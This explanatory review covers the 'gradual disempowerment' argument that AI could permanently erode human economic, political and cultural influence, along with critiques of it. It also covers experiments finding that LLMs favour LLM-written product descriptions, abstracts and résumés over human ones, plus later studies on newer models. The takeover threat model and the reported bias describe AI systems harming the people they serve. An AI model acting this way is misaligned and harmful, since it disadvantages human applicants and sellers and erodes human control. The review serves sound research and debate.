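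The critics and the authors also disagree about how likely gradual disempowerment is. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that it is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Kulveit also considers the risk of a sudden loss of control real and unacceptably high, and agrees that the gradual problem matters most if that doesn't happen first. He adds that the gradual problem makes coups more likely. If so, the risks are hard to separate. In an interview recorded on 21 August 2025 and summarised by Robert Wiblin, Duvenaud gave a 70 to 80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. That figure covers any cause, so it isn't directly comparable with the guess in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*.

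### Whether people would fight back

Petr Jedlička of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences published a detailed sociological critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, in August 2026. He examines *Gradual Disempowerment* together with a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He credits both with looking at economics, politics and culture together, but he thinks they are still too deterministic. In both, technology advances under its own momentum and society mostly puts up with it. He also thinks they include feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out feedback that would slow it down.

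He identifies several social processes that could change the course of events:

- **Interpretation.** People act on what they believe. A healthy bank can fail because its customers think it is failing, and a public that blames AI for layoffs may turn against it even if bad management caused them.
- **Organised resistance.** English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811–1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike over AI and some activists went on hunger strike. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organise.
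- **Different institutions.** The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently, so its effects will probably differ too. Early choices can also last a long time, as when Britain settled on a standard railway gauge in 1846.
- **Attachment and resentment.** In one experiment, children bonded with robots within days. People who grow fond of AI may defend it, while others may rebel against systems that seem to limit their freedom.

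Jedlička imagines open conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals". He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of very powerful AI changes society enough to redirect AI's development. This could happen before the technology arrives, in which case warning people about an outcome could help prevent it.

He is right that the missing feedback matters, and a toy model shows how much. Suppose that for every point of economic influence people lose, they lose *a* points of political influence, and that for every point of political influence they lose, they lose *b* further points of economic influence. An initial economic loss of 10 points then grows to 10 / (1 − *ab*), as long as *ab* lies between −1 and 1. If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the total economic loss is 13.3 points. If both are 0.9, it is 52.6, and if *ab*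 reaches 1, the loss continues until nothing is left. But if job losses provoke voters into taking more political control, *a* is negative. With *a* at −0.5 and *b* at 0.5, the total is only 8 points. Kulveit and colleagues therefore need to show that losses in different systems reinforce each other strongly, and that this effect is stronger than any backlash.

Jedlička's charge that the scenario makes people passive onlookers is less fair. Kulveit and colleagues ask directly whether people would notice and coordinate, and give reasons why coordination might fail. Jedlička acknowledges that they discuss revolt, but considers the discussion marginal because they assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. His own examples give his charge mixed support. The Luddites fought back, but the machines stayed. He concedes that a failed revolt can entrench the existing order, and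 that gradual disempowerment might go on for a long time before unrest interrupts it. His critique is therefore a stronger argument against a smooth decline than against the final outcome.

Kulveit had answered a related objection in *Shell Games and Flinches*. When he says that people will lose economic power, critics often reply that the state will redistribute wealth. When he says that states will need people less, they appeal to culture and democratic institutions, and when he raises culture, they look for a solution in economics or government. He finds each reply reasonable in isolation, but argues that people would be losing influence over all three systems for the same reason, and that each failure would put more strain on the systems still protecting them.

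This reply applies less well to popular resistance, because people can strike or riot even when institutions no longer respond to them. But a strike only hurts an employer who needs the workers. The Hollywood writers had leverage because the studios still needed their scripts. If Kulveit is right about the mechanism, people can resist most effectively early on, when they have lost the least and have the weakest motive to resist.

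### Whether the loss would be permanent

The paper calls the loss "global and permanent", which is a much stronger claim than that people will have less influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates people's effective influence at a given time from 0 to 1. It defines disempowerment as permanent when the score is low and no realistic means of restoring that influence will ever exist again. People could be permanently disempowered in this sense and still be numerous and rich.

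Kulveit and Douglas's case that the loss of human influence would be permanent depends mainly on the claim that AI would remove the old limit on how badly a society can treat its people and survive. They have a good argument that this limit would weaken. It is harder to show that no later crisis, revolt or reform could reverse the change anywhere in the world, especially if Jedlička is right that countries will take different paths.

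*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks whether society could respond to the problems as they emerge. An AI takeover or a coup might become obvious only when it was too late to act, whereas a gradual process should give more warning. This is probably the best reason to give gradual disempowerment a lower priority. However, people might still recognise the harm only after losing the leverage to stop it.

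Any warning system would also need a baseline, because people have never had complete control. In a democracy today, laws and property rights prevent even a clear majority from simply having a particular data centre switched off. One commenter on the original LessWrong announcement wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims, but noted that the comparison with resource-rich states already supplied some. Historical data on such states could show whether and how quickly citizens' influence falls as governments depend less on taxing them, and how often it recovers.

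Matthew Barnett raised a moral objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) on the day Kulveit shared it on another forum. He suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. The aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution, and few people think that was bad. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, and they could share in the rights and prosperity of the new society. The comparison is much weaker if humans could lose the means to survive. It also matters whether the AI systems that gain power have interests that deserve weight.

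### What the authors have done since

Douglas (2025) wrote in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* that much of the interest that followed the paper was in solutions. His list of projects, published on 29 May 2025, favoured breadth over depth, and he thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours. He wanted researchers to study how gradual disempowerment interacts with coups, misaligned AI and AI that improves itself, and to examine the main counterarguments. One is the "strategy-stealing assumption", that people with aligned AI can keep their share of influence by copying whatever strategy a rival AI uses to gain it.

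Under the project list, a commenter disputed the suggestion that developers should aim for AI that complements people. The commenter expected full automation to follow quickly anyway, so this would at best delay it a little or make people somewhat more productive in the meantime. The objection is strong if the delay is short, but a longer delay could be valuable because people would keep their bargaining power while they worked on laws and institutions that don't depend on it.

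Duvenaud, Douglas, Krueger and Kulveit also mentored a project at MATS, a training programme for AI-safety researchers. The project produced *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, July 2025), which considers how people could lose power permanently even if they could still switch AI systems off. Switching the systems off may be of little use once the economy and the government depend on them.

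In his February 2025 essay, Kulveit had also tried to explain why so few people worked on the problem. He thought smart people often "flinched" from the argument and returned to more familiar risks. Researchers at leading AI companies had little institutional incentive to pursue it, and he guessed that fewer than ten economists took it seriously. His example was *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which describes future progress in biology in detail but is vague about what will happen when the current economic system no longer makes sense. Kulveit stressed that this account was subjective and that his co-authors had not agreed on it.

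One reader, who worked on technical alignment, recognised the reaction. The reader could neither refute the concerns nor see what to do about them, and so felt an impulse to dismiss them and continue with more tractable work. This supports Kulveit's account of why people avoid the concerns, but it isn't evidence that the argument is right. The reader also had a legitimate reason to stay with technical alignment, since that work was going well.

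CBS News covered gradual disempowerment on 19 October 2026 in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. The report began with the personal assistants that Meta, Google and OpenAI had recently released. CBS reported that researchers thought the time to prepare was now, and one of them called gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem".

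## Experiments on whether AI systems favour AI-written text

The loss of influence that Kulveit and Douglas describe might happen faster if AI systems that make buying, hiring or recommendation decisions tended to pass over people who do their own writing. Laurito, Davis and colleagues tested for this tendency in *AI–AI bias* (*PNAS*, July 2025), the group's best-documented experiment. LLMs chose items described by LLMs more often than human judges did, a difference the researchers call AI–AI bias.

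Kulveit and Walter Laurito, of the FZI computer science research centre in Karlsruhe, contributed equally, according to the paper's contribution statement. They designed the study with Benjamin Davis, and the three of them ran it and analysed the data with Gavenčiak. Laurito, Davis, Gavenčiak and Ada Böhm supplied the software. Peli Grietzer of Arb Research in Prague wrote the paper with Laurito, Davis and Kulveit.

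Gavenčiak and Böhm had already built the group's InterLab software, which records every call to a model and lets a researcher play one of the parts in an interaction. In this study, the LLM first explained its choice in prose. A second query then asked which option that answer had picked, and InterLab's small role was to help get the reply in a form that a program could count. The post that introduced the toolkit, *InterLab*, proposed more ambitious uses, such as having two people's AI assistants bargain on their behalf. It included a car-sale negotiation as an example for users to try, but reported no results from it.

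### Two descriptions of the same thing

The design comes from studies of hiring discrimination. In a classic Swedish experiment, researchers sent employers identical job applications under Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names, so any difference in the replies had to come from the name. Laurito and colleagues kept the item the same and varied who wrote its description. They did not tell the LLM who had written each description, so it could infer the author only from the text itself.

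The experiments used 109 products from an e-commerce site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The human texts were the original product descriptions, the papers' own abstracts and plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five LLMs wrote the other versions: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. Each of the same five models then saw the human and LLM texts in both orders and had to recommend a product, a paper for a literature review or a film to buy.

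The three tests controlled the content of the texts to different degrees:

- **Products.** GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features without any sales prose, and the writing model worked from that list.
- **Papers.** The model received the whole paper except the abstract. It also received a word limit, since its abstracts otherwise came out two to three times as long as the human ones.
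- **Films.** The model received only the title and year, so it had to write the plot from memory.

The film test is therefore the hardest to interpret. A summary written from memory may leave out or invent parts of the plot, and an LLM might prefer it because of those differences in the story.

### Why the human judges matter

An LLM that picks LLM-written abstracts 78% of the time may be picking better abstracts. To check this, the team gave the same pairs to human research assistants, who did not know which text came from an LLM. If people prefer the LLM's text just as often, its quality could explain the whole preference. The team therefore measured bias as how much more often LLMs chose the LLM's text than people did.

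| Item | Writer | LLMs choosing the LLM's version | People choosing it | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% | 53 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% | 17 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% | 37 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% | −1 |

The result for product descriptions is by far the strongest, because people and LLMs disagreed about which description was better. For abstracts and film summaries written by GPT-4, both preferred the LLM's version and differed only in how often. For film summaries written by GPT-3.5, people and LLMs preferred the LLM's version about equally often.

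Only 13 people took part in the human side of the comparison, six for each kind of item, and they were research assistants, not real customers. If six judges each do an equal share of the work, replacing one who would choose the LLM's text 90% of the time with one who would choose it 30% of the time moves the average by 10 points. That is nearly the whole film gap, but far too little to explain the product gap. Laurito and colleagues call their human test preliminary and its findings not definitive.

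The way the team counted ties also seems to have widened the gap between people and LLMs. People could say that they had no preference, whereas the LLMs had to choose, and the analysis dropped their unclear answers. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives the raw counts. For GPT-3.5's product descriptions, people chose the LLM's text 94 times and the human text 185 times, and had no preference 42 times. The LLM's share is 29% if the total includes ties, as in the *PNAS* paper, and 34% if it doesn't. In the 2024 data, leaving out ties also raises the share of people's choices that went to GPT-4's abstracts from 60% to 65%. This makes little difference to the product result but removes a good part of the gap for papers.

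A more basic limit is that both texts in a pair described the same product, so the imaginary buyer lost nothing by choosing the LLM's version. The experiment therefore shows which description LLMs prefer when the products are equal, but not whether they would accept a worse product because an LLM had described it. Researchers could measure this by cutting the price of the item with the human description until the model switched to it.

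### How a habit can hide a preference

LLMs often favour whichever option comes first. Showing each pair in both orders stops this bias from creating a false preference for LLM text, but the bias can still hide a real preference.

Suppose a model picks the first item in 80% of trials regardless of content. In the other 20%, it chooses by content and picks the LLM-written text nine times out of ten. If the LLM-written text comes first in half of all trials, the model picks it because of its position in 40% of trials (80% × 50%) and because of its content in another 18% (20% × 90%). The total of 58% looks like a weak preference, although the model picks LLM-written text 90% of the time when it chooses by content.

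Order bias was a real problem in the data. GPT-4 chose the first film 73% of the time, and Llama 3.1 did the same with products. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the study's public results and found that order alone decided a median of 40% of items in the runs that recorded the order. Some models favoured the second text instead. GPT-3.5 chose it about nine times in ten when judging GPT-4's film summaries. The true gaps for some models could therefore be larger than those in the table, an effect in the opposite direction to the correction for ties.

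### Whether the LLMs simply write better

In a letter to *PNAS*, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) praised the study but questioned its interpretation. Yu argued that human texts, especially by amateurs, may be less polished than AI texts with the same information. Since LLMs learn to imitate effective communication, their choices might reflect efficiency rather than prejudice. Yu also doubted that the experiment tested for bias based on the writer's identity, because the models weren't told who had written each text and might have preferred a certain style.

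Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that experts had typically written the human texts, since sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and academics work hard on their abstracts. They had included human judges because LLMs might be better writers. They argued that if "effective" means effective at persuading other AI systems, then Yu's explanation describes the danger they were worried about. They accepted that the models might be reacting to style, through a kind of halo effect, but argued that a model that treats prose style as evidence about a product is still making a mistake, and that people who write differently still lose out. They agreed that the study needed a larger and more varied group of human judges.

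The reply is convincing for products, where people preferred the human text, but less so for papers. The style of an abstract may be a fair clue to how well the rest of the paper is written, and a model could notice real differences that six research assistants miss. The 2024 version was more cautious. It concluded that the product test showed discrimination, while allowing that LLMs might be "superhuman" shoppers, and called the result for papers inconclusive.

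Exaggerated sales language is unlikely to be the main cause of the product result. Early tests had produced descriptions that oversold the goods, so Laurito and colleagues also tried a plainer prompt that did not ask for an attractive description. GPT-4 still chose its own descriptions 87% of the time, compared with 88% with the earlier prompt.

### A shared taste

The study first appeared as a 2024 workshop poster, *AIs Favoring AIs*, whose subtitle described LLMs as favouring "their own" content. The *PNAS* title refers only to text by LLMs in general, which fits the data better. Futurism, however, reported that GPT-4 was the most biased towards its own text.

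Żatuchin tested this by comparing how often models chose their own text with how often they chose other models' text. For products, the averages were 78.8% and 77.5%. Across all three kinds of item, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), after adjusting for how attractive each writer's text was and how much each chooser liked LLM text in general. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a 5-point advantage if one existed. GPT-4 often chose its own product descriptions, but every other model also chose GPT-4's descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time.

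Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to the company's business. However, the counts are public, and the rebuilt figures match the published ones in all 75 combinations of writer, chooser and type of item.

Laurito and colleagues feared a "gate tax", meaning that people would have to pay for an LLM's help to get fair treatment from other LLMs. If LLMs all favour the same kind of text, help from any good one should be enough, and the tax stays low as long as that help is cheap. The tax would be much higher if every applicant had to guess which model an employer used. The researchers also feared, more speculatively, that AI agents would come to trade mostly with each other, and a shared preference makes that easier to imagine.

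The bias may be less uniform in hiring. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had LLMs write alternative versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common. Most of the LLMs strongly preferred their own version to the human one, even after controls for quality, and the bias exceeded 80% for GPT-4o on the study's measure. When the alternative came from another LLM, DeepSeek-V3 consistently preferred its own version, but GPT-4o showed no consistent preference. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same LLM as the employer were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. Telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from, or having it vote together with smaller models, reduced the bias against human text by 17 to 63%.

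### Newer models

All five models in the *PNAS* study are old by the standards of 2026, and the résumé study used models from roughly the same period. Evidence on newer models is mixed and comes from different tasks.

The best counter-evidence comes from *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 ranked summaries written by people and by the same five models. The study excluded each model's judgements of its own summaries. Human summaries won 70 to 95% of the comparisons when the models did the ranking, and 66 to 90% when people did. By the definition in the *PNAS* paper, the models showed no AI–AI bias, and if anything they favoured human summaries slightly more than people did.

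But Liu and colleagues asked the models to score each summary for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, while an AI shopping assistant is usually given no such criteria. Human raters also found the human-written summaries more informative, so there was a real difference in quality for the models to detect. A model could pass this test and still favour LLM prose when two descriptions contain the same facts.

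Newer models are also better at telling whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that GPT-4o could do this with only 55% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%. This supports Yu's suspicion that the older models were reacting to style, since GPT-4o had a strong bias in the résumé study but could barely identify AI prose when asked. The evidence is not conclusive, because a model can respond to a pattern that it cannot name.

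A model that is told whether a person or an AI wrote a text could favour either. Meredith Martin and Wouter Haverals had 556 people and a panel of LLMs compare pairs of texts with authorship labels that were sometimes false. Both groups favoured texts labelled as human-written, according to *Everyone prefers human writers, even AI* (2025), an account by Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities. Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale of the University of Zurich collected 192,000 assessments from four LLMs, including o3-mini and Grok 2, and found biased judgements only when the models received information about the source. LLMs wrote all the texts in their study, however, so it could not have detected a preference for LLM prose over human prose.

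Even when the sources are explicitly labelled, the direction of the bias depends on how the models are asked. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight LLMs how much they trusted human experts and algorithms, and all eight gave the experts higher ratings on average. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, and asked them to bet on one of the two. Each was the better predictor in half of the trials, but the models bet on the algorithm more often in all six tasks, and in about 70% of cases in two of them. The main data date from mid-2024.

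It is therefore unclear whether the original effect persists. The product result is good evidence about the models of 2023 and 2024, and the summary study shows that newer models don't favour LLM text in every setting. A more direct check would be to run the original product test on current models, with many more human judges and with the authors' names sometimes shown.
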